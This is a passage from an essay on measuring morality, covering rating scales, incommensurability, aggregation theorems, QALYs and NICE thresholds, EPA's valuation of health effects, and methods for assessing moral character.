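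The hospital could make the same mistake. Patients on a maternity ward may compare the staff's honesty with that of a trusted midwife, while patients in the emergency department compare it with what they expect from strangers. If both wards average 6 out of 7, that doesn't show that their staff are equally honest. Raters can also mean different intensities by the same words. Chituc gives the example of "supertasters", who experience every taste more intensely, so "very strong" means something stronger to them. Ordinary ten-point scales hide this difference. In work on anger, Chituc and colleagues twice replicated a reported difference between the sexes on a ten-point scale, but it reliably disappeared on a scale that taste researchers had designed to deal with this problem.

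Magnitude estimation doesn't by itself show that wrongness has a ratio scale, because participants produce ratios when the researcher asks for them. A simple check is whether the ratios multiply. If people call theft twice as wrong as a broken promise, and assault three times as wrong as theft, they should call assault six times as wrong as a broken promise. If they say four, the numbers may still give a better order than ratings do, but "three times as wrong" can't be taken literally. There is some independent support for a sense of magnitude. *Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude* used a preliminary study to establish the relative severity of 20 violations before a second group took part. It concludes that the mind represents severity as a quantity, though the steps in that quantity could still be very uneven.

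Researchers can also supply several benchmarks. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, 151 undergraduates rated wrongness on a scale from 0 to 100 with six crimes marked on it, using values from a national survey of crime severity. A noise disturbance stood at 1, a fatal stabbing at 35 and a bomb that killed twenty people at 70. These shared reference points make the answers easier to compare. But the scale also treated killing twenty people with a bomb as twice as wrong as stabbing one person to death, and a student who disagreed had no good way to say so.

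Even with a shared benchmark, it is hard to measure how far apart two acts are, because people are more willing to rate an act as worse than the benchmark than as less bad. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. People who judged the lesser wrong first readily condemned the greater one more strongly, but those who judged the greater wrong first often condemned the lesser one just as strongly, even when it was clearly less bad. A study that uses murder as its benchmark may therefore find smaller differences than one that uses a parking offence. The order of the acts is more robust than the distances between them, and a careful researcher would try both mild and severe benchmarks.

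### Two wards that nobody can rank

So far, each example has involved only one quality. Suppose the hospital now rates each ward on two, honesty and kindness. Ward A scores 9.5 out of 10 for honesty and "middle" for kindness. Ward B scores 8 for honesty and "high" for kindness. Assume the ratings are valid and the hospital wants to know which ward treats its patients better overall.

Philosophers call two goods *incommensurable* if no common unit can weigh them exactly against each other. Some comparisons are still possible without one. A ward that was both less honest and less kind than ward A would be worse. Comparison gets harder when one ward is more honest and the other is kinder.

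The *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that some such pairs can't be placed in a single order. Suppose that thoughtful people compare the two wards carefully and can't judge either one better. Now suppose that ward A improves very slightly, from 9.5 to 9.6 for honesty, with everything else unchanged. The improved ward is better than A, so if A and B were equally good, it would also be better than B. But most people who couldn't choose between A and B still can't choose between the improved ward and B. So A and B were not equally good, and neither was better than the other.

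If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare, the wards are incomparable and completeness fails. Joseph Raz is the best-known defender of that conclusion. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues instead for a fourth relation, *parity*. Two things on a par are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

Chang argues against incomparability in small steps, starting with a much worse version of ward A that has "middle" kindness and only 3 for honesty. Ward B is clearly better than this ward, so the two are comparable. The worse ward's honesty is then raised a little at a time until it reaches 9.5. Chang holds that a tiny change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If so, A and B are comparable, and since none of the three usual relations holds between them, there must be a fourth. The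 principle about tiny changes is the obvious step to question, because it has the same form as the claim that removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap. Chang thinks the two cases differ, but a reader who distrusts reasoning by small steps has some reason to doubt the principle.

Defenders of completeness reply to both Raz and Chang that people don't know which ward is better. There may be a fact about it that is too fine for anyone to detect, which would explain why an extra tenth of a point for honesty leaves them undecided. Others think people are undecided because "better overall" is vague and, like "bald", has no sharp boundary.

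Whichever of these views is right, the managers would be claiming more than anybody knows if they gave each ward a single overall score. Such scores also can't represent parity. If A and B have the same total, the slightest improvement to A puts it ahead, but if they are on a par, a slight improvement need not make A better than B. Further investigation makes sense if the problem is ignorance, but it won't produce a winner if the wards are on a par.

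### Adding honesty to kindness

The managers may want a total anyway, and to get one they must turn "middle" and "high" into numbers. Suppose an analyst codes them as 2 and 3. Ward A then has 9.5 + 2 = 11.5 and ward B has 8 + 3 = 11, so A ranks higher. If a colleague codes them as 2 and 5 instead, ward A still has 11.5 but ward B has 8 + 5 = 13, so B ranks higher.

Both analysts' arithmetic is correct, and both codings put "high" above "middle", which is all the kindness ratings established. If *k* is the number of honesty points that the step from "middle" to "high" kindness is worth, A's lead is 1.5 − *k*, so ward A scores higher when *k* is below 1.5 and ward B when it is above. By choosing 1 and 3, the analysts each answered, possibly without noticing, the moral question they were meant to use the total to answer. Firms that rate companies on several social criteria have to make the same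 kind of choice.

Assumptions about the scale can also change a research result. Kupfer and colleagues found no significant evidence that an actor's intent matters more for some kinds of moral wrong than for others. According to *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026), the effect becomes significant when the same answers are treated as ordinal instead of assuming equal steps between ratings. A new replication also found a small effect.

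### An impossibility theorem and what it assumes

One might hope for a cleverer formula that combines honesty and kindness without depending on arbitrary codes. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya appears to rule this out. Hedden and Nebel state a version of it that follows from her results. It concerns at least three things to be compared, such as wards, and at least two groups of dimensions. Each group has an ordinal, interval or ratio scale, and dimensions in different groups can't be compared with each other. The theorem shows that no method of combining the dimensions can meet all of these conditions:

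- Whatever the scores are, the method gives a complete and transitive overall order.
- Two wards with the same scores on every dimension come out equal overall.
- How two wards compare depends only on their own scores, and not on those of any third ward.
- A ward with higher scores on every dimension comes out better overall.
- If one ward comes out better than another, it still does so after sufficiently small changes to the scores.
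- Rescaling the numbers in any way their scales permit, separately for each group, leaves the overall order unchanged.
- No single group of dimensions settles the whole order by itself.

The conditions on the list conflict, though each looks harmless, and the two wards show why. Suppose honesty is measured on an interval scale and kindness on an ordinal scale with as many grades as necessary, and the method ranks A, which leads on honesty, above B, which leads on kindness. The ranking has to stay the same even if rescaling shrinks A's lead in honesty from 1.5 points to 0.001 and relabelling stretches B's lead in kindness by any amount. The first three conditions together also make the method depend only on the numbers, so it must give the same ranking for any other wards that have those numbers. The slightest lead in honesty therefore beats any lead in kindness, and kindness can at most break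 ties in honesty.

The condition about small changes rules out even that role for kindness. If the kinder of two equally honest wards ranked higher, it should still rank higher after a tiny drop in its honesty, but any drop puts it below the other ward. If the method had ranked B above A, honesty would have counted for nothing by the same reasoning. The method can't rank A and B as equal either, because it would then also have to rank B as equal to a ward slightly better than A in both respects.

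It would be remarkable if this showed that nobody can be a better nurse overall than anybody else. Giving up one of the conditions would avoid the result, but most of the options have drawbacks. Without transitivity, the managers could go back to comparing wards by which scores higher on more dimensions, but they could then find that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Without the condition about small changes, they could put honesty first and use kindness only to break ties, but a ward with 9.5 for honesty would then rank above one with 9.4, however cruel the staff of the higher-ranked ward were. Hedden and Nebel consider such strict priorities highly implausible for many concepts.

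Their own reply is that the theorem rests on too narrow a view of measurement, specifically in its condition about rescaling. In their example, two observers measure the length, width and height of some objects, and one observer's numbers are all double the other's. The observers may disagree about how big the objects are, or they may agree and one of them is using half-inches. A framework that contains only numbers can't distinguish the two cases. It therefore turns the sensible rule that changing units should not change the verdict into a much stronger rule that real changes should not change it either.

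The argument about the wards relies on this move. Dividing every honesty score by a hundred changes nothing on the wards. But if two wards really differed in honesty by only a hundredth as much as A and B do, kindness might well decide between them. Hedden and Nebel propose working with the properties themselves instead of the numbers assigned to them, such as 5 kilograms instead of the number 5. "High kindness" would then stand for a definite way of treating patients, such as sitting with them until they have no more questions, and coding it as 3 or as 5 wouldn't change how much it matters. Without the strong rule about rescaling, many methods of combining the dimensions meet all the other conditions.

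This reply seems right but limited. Someone could object that nobody could know that two situations call for different verdicts if they differ only in ways the scales don't measure. Hedden and Nebel mention an argument of this sort and answer that it relies on much more contentious claims than the idea that units don't matter. The objection is weak in the hospital case because a visitor can see what the nurses do and needn't rely on the grades alone.

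Although the reply removes an obstacle, Hedden and Nebel don't defend any particular way of combining dimensions, and they suspect that none would suit every concept. The managers can't use statistical software to find *k* in the data, so someone has to decide how much honesty the nurses' extra time at the bedside is worth and give moral reasons for the answer.

### Comparisons that don't depend on the exact weight

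The managers may be able to defend a range for *k* even if they can't defend a single value. Suppose they agree that the step from "middle" to "high" kindness is worth between 1 and 3 points of honesty. They can then accept only the comparisons that hold for every value in that range. This is one way to give up completeness while keeping transitivity.

Wards A and B stay unranked because A's lead of 1.5 − *k* is positive at one end of the range and negative at the other. This is still true if A improves to 9.6, which fits the intuition behind the small-improvement argument. A third ward, C, has 7 for honesty and "middle" kindness, and a fourth, D, has 5 for honesty and "high" kindness. Ward A is better than C because it is more honest and equally kind. It is also better than D, because its lead of 4.5 − *k* is at least 1.5 anywhere in the range. Ward B is better than both C and D without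 any weighing, since it is more honest than either and at least as kind. C and D can't be ranked because C's lead over D, 2 − *k*, also changes sign within the range.

The hospital therefore has two wards that are clearly better than the other two, and no order within either pair. This result depends on the range allowed for *k*. If *k* could be any positive number, A would no longer be clearly better than D, and the only comparisons left would be those where one ward is at least as good as the other in every respect. A wider range is easier to defend but lets the managers rank fewer wards, so they should publish the range with the results.

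Such rough comparisons also fit the evidence about people's judgements. Participants disagreed widely about the middle of the list of wrongs but much less about its ends, and they easily ranked a war crime above a prank once they saw the two together. A hospital that wants to use such judgements would do better to show raters two wards side by side than to collect separate marks out of seven. It could then report that wards A and B are ahead of C and D without ranking A against B.

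## Counting benefit and harm to people

When a company offers a new drug to a health service on a fixed budget, the service has to compare the drug with other treatments, because whatever it spends on the drug it can't spend on other patients. This is partly why people have taken measurement further with benefit and harm than with any other part of ethics. Governments now put numbers on years of life and on small risks of death, and they use those numbers to help decide who gets treated.

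### Bentham's calculus and Robbins's objection

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, set out a way to measure pleasure and pain in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For one person, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Someone judging an act also considers its fecundity, which is the chance that a pleasure leads to more pleasures or a pain to more pains, and its purity, which is the chance that it doesn't lead to the opposite. The last factor is extent, the number of people affected. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this full calculation before every decision, but he thought people should keep it in mind.

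Suppose a vaccine gives 1,000 people a sore arm for two days and saves five of them from two weeks of severe illness. That is 2,000 days of soreness against 70 days of illness. If a day of illness is ten times as bad as a day with a sore arm, the vaccine does more harm than good (2,000 against 700). If it is thirty times as bad, the vaccine does slightly more good than harm (2,100 against 2,000). The days and the people are easy to count, but the result depends on how much worse a day of illness is than a day of soreness. It also depends on comparing one person's soreness with another's illness, since nearly everyone with a sore arm would have stayed well anyway.

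In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the economist Lionel Robbins objected to comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Economists often argued that the rich should be taxed to help the poor because a pound brings more satisfaction to a poor person than to a rich one. Robbins replied that no observation shows that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. A person's choices reveal how they rank their own options, and introspection gives them access only to their own mind. In a later article, he retold a story about a British official who explained Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could not see how to prove him wrong.

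Robbins didn't want governments to stop making such comparisons. He thought that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was an ethical assumption, and that economists should present it as one.

The economist John Harsanyi answered in the 1950s that people routinely compare satisfactions by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. They can be wrong, but they have evidence. If two people behave alike in every observable respect, he argued, there is no reason to suppose that one has ten times the other's capacity for happiness. The Brahmin would therefore have to point to an observable difference that supports his claim. The argument helps less with smaller differences between people who do behave differently, such as a stoic and a complainer with the same broken leg.

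Harsanyi also proved that, under certain assumptions, the moral ranking of gambles must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, and that the moral ranking works in the same way. It also assumes that if everybody is indifferent between two gambles, neither is morally better. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so comparisons between people still have to come from somewhere else.

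One objection is that the sum leaves out fairness. If a hospital has a single dose and two patients who need it equally, giving it to Ann has the same expected sum of utilities as tossing a coin for it. Most people think the coin toss is fairer, but ranking it higher for that reason violates Harsanyi's assumption about moral rankings. Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that a sum of these utilities need not be a sum of people's well-being. Suppose Ann is indifferent between moderate pain for certain and a coin toss between severe pain and none. Her utility for moderate pain is then halfway between her utilities for severe pain and no pain. But she may just dislike gambling, in which case moderate pain could be closer to severe pain than to none in how bad it is for her.

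### What would it mean to add two people's well-being?

Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, asks whether there is such a thing as the sum of people's well-being. The sum of two rods' lengths is the length of the rods laid end to end. Hardness has no such operation. Diamond's number on the Mohs scale is the sum of the numbers for topaz and gypsum, but diamond isn't as hard as the two put together in any sense. For well-being to add up as length does, there must be a natural way to combine things that are good for people so that the combination is as good as the sum of its parts.

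Laying rods end to end works as a way to measure length because it meets five conditions. The order of the rods by length is complete and transitive, and three joined rods have the same length however they are grouped. The fourth condition, *independence*, is that joining the same rod to two others never changes which of those two is longer. The fifth, the *Archimedean* condition, is that no rod is infinitely longer than another, so enough copies of a small difference will exceed any large one. When all five hold, a ratio scale follows, and nobody has to choose its zero, because a thing has zero value if joining it to anything else makes no difference.

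One of the operations Nebel tries on well-being joins stretches of a life. The sum of your well-being and mine would be the value of a life made up of a stretch as good as your whole life, followed by one as good as mine. Independence then implies that order does not matter, so a life that goes from misery to happiness is no better than the same life in reverse. The Archimedean condition implies that for any wonderful life, however long, some amount of barely worthwhile time would be better.

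Another proposal combines whole lives by placing them side by side in a population. One then has to say what quantity increases as people are added. If it is the goodness of the population, the proposal presupposes that one population is better than another exactly when its total well-being is larger. Egalitarians deny this, including many who want to count total well-being as one consideration among several. If it is the amount of well-being in the population, the proposal assumes what it was meant to explain. If it is how good things are for the people in the population, the Archimedean condition fails. When everyone in a small group is better off than everyone in a large one, it is natural to think that things are better for the small group, however many people are in the large one.

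We could also imagine the lives in sequence, as if one person lived yours and then mine without remembering yours. But on some theories of personal identity, nobody could survive such a change. The proposal also implies that anyone with a good life would do best to live it again and again. And it can't account for the tragedy of a person who devotes one life to justice and then, in the next, ruins everything they achieved.

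The last proposal combines facts, such as the fact that Ann is happy today. A combination can matter in addition to its parts. For example, a happy childhood followed by a sad old age may be worse than the two considered separately. Nebel therefore replaces the facts with others that are equally good and don't interact. This avoids most of the earlier problems, but it requires that, for any number of people, equally good facts that don't interact could all be true of a single person at once. If the most important goods in life consist in how its parts fit together, such substitutes may not exist.

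Nebel leaves open whether there is a sum of well-being. Much practical work does not need one, because it adds up only gains and losses. If it makes sense to say that a treatment benefits Cat twice as much as Ann, we can add up a group of patients' gains without knowing how well off any of them is in total. But when the number of people varies, as in population policy, we must know whether an extra life adds to the total or subtracts from it.

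### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists have narrowed the problem further by measuring health instead of well-being. Their main unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in worse health falls in between, or below 0 if people think the state is worse than death.

A common way to find these weights is the *time trade-off*. An interviewer describes a state of health, perhaps constant moderate pain and trouble walking, and offers a choice between ten years in that state and a shorter time in full health. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If that happens at seven years, the state has a weight of 7/10, or 0.7. Researchers usually ask a sample of the public and average the answers. Patients in drug trials then fill in a short questionnaire on topics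 such as pain and mobility, and analysts look up the weight for each pattern of answers.

Suppose a patient can expect six years at a weight of 0.5, and a new drug would give her ten years at 0.7. Without the drug she has 6 × 0.5 = 3 QALYs, and with it 10 × 0.7 = 7, so she gains 4. If the drug costs £80,000 more than her present care, each QALY gained costs £20,000. (Real analyses also discount later years.) The result is fairly sensitive to the weights. If the weight with the drug is 0.6, she gains only 3 QALYs, and each costs about £26,700.

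The position of zero matters too. Adding 0.1 to every weight would leave the differences between states of health unchanged, but the gain would rise from 4 to 4.4 because the drug adds four years of life. So the QALY needs more than an interval scale, and it depends heavily on the decision to put zero at death. It also assumes that the values of stretches of a life add up, the assumption that troubled Nebel. Respondents may not value their lives this way. Someone who would give up three years out of ten might refuse to give up a third of her last year if her daughter's baby is due in the autumn, in which case no single weight describes how she values her state.

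The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, counts losses instead of gains, so 0 stands for full health and 1 for death. Someone who lives ten years with a condition weighted 0.3 and then dies twenty years early has lost 3 + 20 = 23 DALYs. Researchers developed the DALY in the early 1990s to compare how much damage different diseases do around the world. The first version gave a year of young adulthood more weight than a year of infancy or old age, a moral judgement that later versions dropped.

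### The price England pays

When the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the NHS in England should fund, it compares their cost per QALY with a threshold range, which for many years was £20,000 to £30,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a medicine had to cost less than £20,000 per QALY for a routine recommendation, that committees also considered matters such as uncertainty and innovation when the cost fell within the range, and that a medicine above £30,000 did not count as cost-effective.

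The range is now £25,000 to £35,000, and NICE applies it to both new and current appraisals. The drug in the example used to be at the lower limit and is now well under it. NICE already recommended 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluated, around 70 a year, and expects the change to add three to five.

The government chose to raise NICE's threshold by £5,000 per healthy year, although nobody had discovered that a healthy year was worth that much more. NICE considers it proper for the government to make this decision in a tax-funded health service. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that this was the first formal increase since NICE began in 1999. The threshold is a policy about what to buy, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a measurement of what a year of life is worth.

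The policy may not even produce the most health. In 2015 Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated that the NHS gained one QALY for roughly every £13,000 it spent on existing services. If that is right, the £80,000 that buys 4 QALYs for our patient would have bought about 6 for other people. The estimate is old and economists dispute it, but if the threshold is above the true figure, some approved drugs reduce the nation's health overall. The patients who lose out are hard to identify, and no company campaigns for them.

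### Disability, fairness and whose preferences count

If two people would die without treatment and live ten more years with it, QALYs can assign different values to saving them. One is otherwise healthy and gains 10 QALYs. The other uses a wheelchair, and their health state has a weight of 0.7, so they gain 7. Saving the second person's life is then worth less because of a disability unrelated to the treatment. Disability advocates regard this as discrimination, and since 2010 US law has barred a federal institute that studies how well treatments work from using cost-per-QALY thresholds.

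Bodies like NICE assess treatments for whole groups of patients and don't choose between two individuals, but that defence doesn't help when the treatment is for a disabling condition. A drug that extends the lives of people with muscular dystrophy without making them stronger will look like poor value because they remain disabled.

One repair is to give every added year of life the same weight, whoever gains it. With a weight of 1, the patient in the earlier example gains 4 for her four extra years and 1.2 for the improvement from 0.5 to 0.7 during the first six, for a total of 5.2. A second drug that gave her the same improvement for six years and then four more years at only 0.5 would also score 5.2, although she would clearly prefer the first. Ordinary QALYs distinguish the two drugs, at 4 and 3.2. It seems that one measure can't both reflect better health in the added years and value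 those years equally regardless of health, so an agency has to decide which matters more or report both totals.

The choice of whom to ask raises a similar difficulty. People who live with a long-term condition often rate it as less bad than people who only imagine it. Suppose the public gives a condition 0.4 and patients give it 0.6. Using the patients' figure would raise the measured benefit of prolonging their lives, since ten extra years would count as 6 QALYs instead of 4, but lower that of a cure, since ten years of restored health would gain them 4 QALYs instead of 6. Neither group's answers are a neutral measure of how bad the condition is. Patients know what it is like, which is a strong reason to listen to them, but some have adapted by giving up things they once cared about. Taxpayers, any of whom might fall ill, also have some claim to decide what their money buys.

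A QALY also counts the same whoever receives it, so one year gained by each of twenty people counts the same as twenty years gained by one person. Since 2022 NICE has partly departed from this by giving extra weight to severe illness. It compares the QALYs patients can expect under current care with those other people of the same age and sex can expect. If patients can expect 12 to 18 fewer QALYs, or 85 to 95 per cent fewer, NICE multiplies any gain by 1.2. If the shortfall is greater, it multiplies the gain by 1.7.

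Suppose the drug in the example costs £150,000, which is £37,500 per QALY and too expensive. The patient expects 3 QALYs without it. If her peers expect 20, she is 17 short, so her gain of 4 counts as 4.8 and the cost per QALY falls to £31,250, which is within the range. If she is younger and her peers expect 25, she is 22 short, so her gain counts as 6.8 and the cost per QALY falls to about £22,000. The drug then passes easily. Severity weighting therefore tends to favour the young, which not everyone will welcome.

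NICE can also accept higher prices where a disease involves significant health inequalities, and for ultra-rare diseases it uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. At the top of that range, £3 million buys 10 QALYs, while at £30,000 each it would buy 100. This trade-off may be justified, since people with rare diseases did not choose them and companies have little incentive to develop their drugs. But nobody could see how large it was without the QALY, which is perhaps the best argument for counting. Critics who object to the weights can also recalculate with their own. If a committee approved drugs on general impressions, the same patients would lose out, but critics would have no figures to check.

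### The value of a statistical life

Many policies slightly reduce a risk for a large number of people, and nobody learns whose lives they saved. To put a dollar value on this benefit, American agencies use the *value of a statistical life*. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong*, from Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute in Washington, defines it as what people will pay for a lower risk of death, divided by the reduction in risk. If people will pay $10 on average to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 × 100,000, or $1 million. Together, 100,000 such people would pay $1 million for a measure expected to prevent one death among them.

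The institute says that this is not the value of a human life, though the name is unfortunate. The $10 reflects how people trade money against small risks. Economists infer it from the extra pay that workers require for dangerous jobs, from purchases such as safer cars, and from surveys. The method doesn't imply that anyone would accept $1 million in exchange for certain death.

The most serious objection is that poorer people can pay less for safety. If an agency used each neighbourhood's own figure, cleaning the air would seem more worthwhile in rich districts than in poor ones. Agencies avoid this by using one average for everybody. That is a moral choice added to the data, and I think most readers would agree it is the right one. The method also gives the death of a 90-year-old the same weight as the death of a child, whereas QALYs would count the years each had left.

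### Costs in dollars and benefits in tons

For decades the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used this method to value the deaths that cleaner air prevents. Most of the benefit came from cutting ozone and PM2.5 (particles less than 2.5 micrometres across). In its January 2026 economic analysis of a rule on new gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". It would report tons of emissions instead until it had enough confidence in its models.

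The EPA argued that its past estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It often used one national figure for the benefit of cutting each ton of pollution, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather, the chemistry of the air and how many people live nearby. It also said that the effects of pollution are increasingly uncertain at low concentrations, especially below the legal limits.

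The same analysis estimates that the rule will save turbine operators between $33.8 million and $87.0 million, at a discount rate of 3 per cent. For nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, it gives a rise of 41 to 88 tons in 2027 and a fall of 15 to 296 tons in 2032. To judge whether the rule does more good than harm, a reader has to weigh dollars against tons without any help. EPA's stricter 2024 proposal came with an estimate of up to $670 million in health benefits, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

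EPA has a point about the national figure per ton, but that is a reason to publish a wide range. Resources for the Future points out that EPA's own software already produces such ranges. It adds that successive scientific reviews have supported the evidence of harm below the legal limits, which are policy decisions, not safety thresholds. Costs are also uncertain, though EPA printed the totals to three significant figures. For smaller turbines, it lacked data on the controls it expected operators to use, so it substituted the cost of another technology and acknowledged that the result was probably too high.

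An EPA spokesperson told Axios that declining to put a dollar value on health effects does not mean ignoring them (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). Officials may well consider those effects, but leaving them out of a comparison of totals has the same result as valuing them at zero. Suppose a rule costs $50 million and prevents between 2 and 20 deaths, and the agency values a statistical life at $10 million. The benefit is between $20 million and $200 million, so the rule might or might not be worthwhile. If the agency leaves the benefit out, the rule appears certain to lose $50 million. An agency that distrusts its estimate of deaths could at least report the break-even point, which here is five deaths, and let readers judge whether the rule is likely to prevent that many.

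The practice has since spread to a larger decision, EPA's February 2026 repeal of amendments that had tightened limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* quotes the agency's statement that it "did not quantify or monetize" the health effects. States and campaign groups have challenged the repeal in court, but Greenberg Traurig's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* reported in June that the judges had not yet received substantial arguments on the merits.

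In September EPA also repealed most of the 2024 greenhouse gas standards for power plants, which EPA (2026) expects to save up to $310 billion. Burning more coal and gas puts more fine particles and ozone into the air. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimates that the health benefits lost through this repeal alone are worth more than double EPA's savings. It projects 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050 from the combined effect of this repeal, the repeal of greenhouse gas standards for cars, and a further proposal on vehicle pollution. These estimates depend on a chain of models, from the electricity grid to the value of a statistical life, and could be far off. But even with climate damage left out, the savings from the power plant repeal would exceed the lost health benefits only if the health estimate were more than double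 the true figure.

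## Measuring a person's moral character

Deaths from air pollution can in principle be counted, even if the estimates are poor. Character is harder to measure, because the acts that reveal it also depend on money and on who is watching. Psychologists have tried for about a century, by asking people about themselves, asking their friends about them, giving them chances to cheat and, more recently, studying their genes and brains.

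Sun and Schwitzgebel ask what it would take to build a "moralometer", an instrument that measures how morally good a person is overall compared with other people. Their paper was partly an adversarial collaboration between Sun, a psychologist whose research depends on measures of this kind, and Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who has often argued that people know themselves badly. They agree that nobody is likely to build an accurate moralometer, but that narrower measures can be useful.

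### What an overall score has to get right

Sun and Schwitzgebel set out four conceptual requirements for an overall score of a person's moral character. There must be general facts about how good a person is, and the measure must identify the right characteristics as good or bad, weigh them correctly against each other, and keep the same meaning across people, groups and times. Disputes about moral realism and particularism bear on whether those general facts exist, and incommensurability limits how exactly the characteristics can be weighed. For example, it is hard to say whether someone who regularly helps others for selfish reasons is better than someone with pure intentions who rarely follows through.

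A researcher could rely on common opinion to decide which characteristics are good. Students at two American universities agreed almost perfectly about which traits matter morally (a correlation of 0.98), with compassion, honesty and fairness near the top. But common opinion once accepted slavery and condemned homosexuality. A researcher who relies on moral theory instead has to choose a theory, and experts disagree about which is right. A strictly utilitarian score might rank a man who is unpleasant to everyone he meets, but whose donations save two lives a year, above a woman who is very kind to her family but never gives to charity. That ranking may be right, but most people would not recognise the score as a measure of morality, and it would poorly predict whom they admire.

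The researcher can avoid the choice by using *flexible* criteria, which let each judge decide what counts. In the simplest version, judges answer "How moral is Abigail?" on a scale from 0 to 100. But they may then be answering different questions. Suppose Abigail deserves 8 for compassion, 8 for fairness, 3 for respect for authority and 2 for purity, while Chien-Ho deserves 6, 6, 6 and 5. A judge who cares only about compassion and fairness puts Abigail ahead by 16 to 12. A judge who counts all four equally puts Chien-Ho ahead by 23 to 21. Someone who sees only the final marks can't tell whether the judges disagree about what Abigail is like or about which traits matter morally.

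With *fixed* criteria, the researcher chooses the items and their weights, and everyone can see what they are. But the same item may differ in moral significance from person to person. For example, giving ten dollars to charity means more from someone who can barely pay the rent.

Schwitzgebel had run into this problem earlier, when he and Joshua Rust studied whether ethics professors behave better than other professors. Their list of behaviours included voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, giving blood, avoiding meat and answering students' emails. In *Are ethicists more or less ethical*, Klugman objects that such a list leaves out context. A respondent who thinks people should ring their mothers every week may not have done so for years because his mother is dead, and a gay man may not have given blood because American rules effectively barred him.

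The objection rules out using the list to grade one professor. It is weaker against comparing two groups, because about as many ethicists as chemists have probably lost their mothers, so the error largely cancels out. Klugman also objects that nobody justified the choice of these behaviours, which applies to both uses.

### Asking people about themselves

Self-report is the cheapest method, and it draws on information that nobody else has. People know most of what they have done and at least something about why. Researchers can also ask about situations that have never arisen, which records of past conduct can't cover. For example, the HEXACO, a widely used personality questionnaire, includes an item on whether people would steal a million dollars if they knew they would never get caught.

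People may not give that answer candidly, though. Anglim and colleagues, cited by Sun and Schwitzgebel, compared people who completed the HEXACO as part of a job application with people who completed it for research, with nothing at stake. The applicants scored higher on sincerity (*d* = 0.50) and much higher on fairness (*d* = 0.86), where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant scored higher than about 69 per cent of the research group on sincerity and about 80 per cent on fairness.

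The two groups consisted of different people, so part of the gap could be real, but job applicants are probably not that much fairer than everybody else. A hospital that used the questionnaire to choose a ward manager would select partly for willingness to give the expected answer. A candidate who admitted having once blamed a colleague for her own mistake would score lower, even though the hospital wanted candour.

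If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the scores would still rank people correctly. Sun and Schwitzgebel worry more about *rating inversion*, in which better people rate themselves lower than worse people do. A man who has thought hard about sexism may notice traces of it in himself that a more sexist man would miss. Better people may also hold themselves to higher standards, and humble people may be reluctant to praise themselves.

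As evidence that inversion is plausible, they cite a study by Sedikides and colleagues in which prisoners rated themselves more moral, kind, honest, trustworthy and dependable than the average member of the community. Obeying the law was the only characteristic tested on which they didn't rate themselves above average. This is good evidence that people flatter themselves, but it isn't yet evidence of inversion, because people outside prison also tend to think themselves better than average. One would need to know whether prisoners rate themselves more highly than other people rate themselves, and whether they really are less kind.

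Sociability, though not a moral trait, offers a cleaner example. Mexicans rate their own sociability lower than Americans rate theirs, but audio recordings of daily life show Mexicans being more sociable. Researchers could discover this because they could record how long people talked, whereas they have no comparable way to record honesty.

### Asking people who know them

Friends, partners and colleagues have less reason to protect a person's self-image, and they judge the person's actions more than their intentions. But they also miss a lot. A colleague can see a nurse being brusque with a patient, but to catch her in a lie he has to know the truth and realise that she is misrepresenting it. Such informants are therefore likely to be better judges of compassion than of honesty.

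Informants judge a person's character more accurately if they know the person well, but less accurately and more generously if they like the person. The best informant would know the person well and not particularly like them, but most people have few such acquaintances. People who can judge impartially usually know less about the person. When researchers let participants choose their own informants, participants tend to nominate people who think well of them, and the informants' ratings are even more favourable than the participants' self-ratings.

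Sun and Schwitzgebel recommend using several informants in different roles, such as a friend, a partner and a colleague, with the same mix of roles for each person being rated. Averaging the informants' ratings removes errors that differ from one informant to the next, but not errors they share. For example, a Nazi rated only by other Nazis will get a high average.

In *What is the moral person like?*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson use the disagreement between sources instead of averaging it away. With two samples totalling 458 people, they divided moral impressions into what a person and their informants agree on, what only the person sees, and what only the informants see. The shared part is the best candidate for character, because one person's vanity can't produce it alone. But a treasurer who has hidden a theft and thinks himself honest will also score well on that part.

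### Watching what people do

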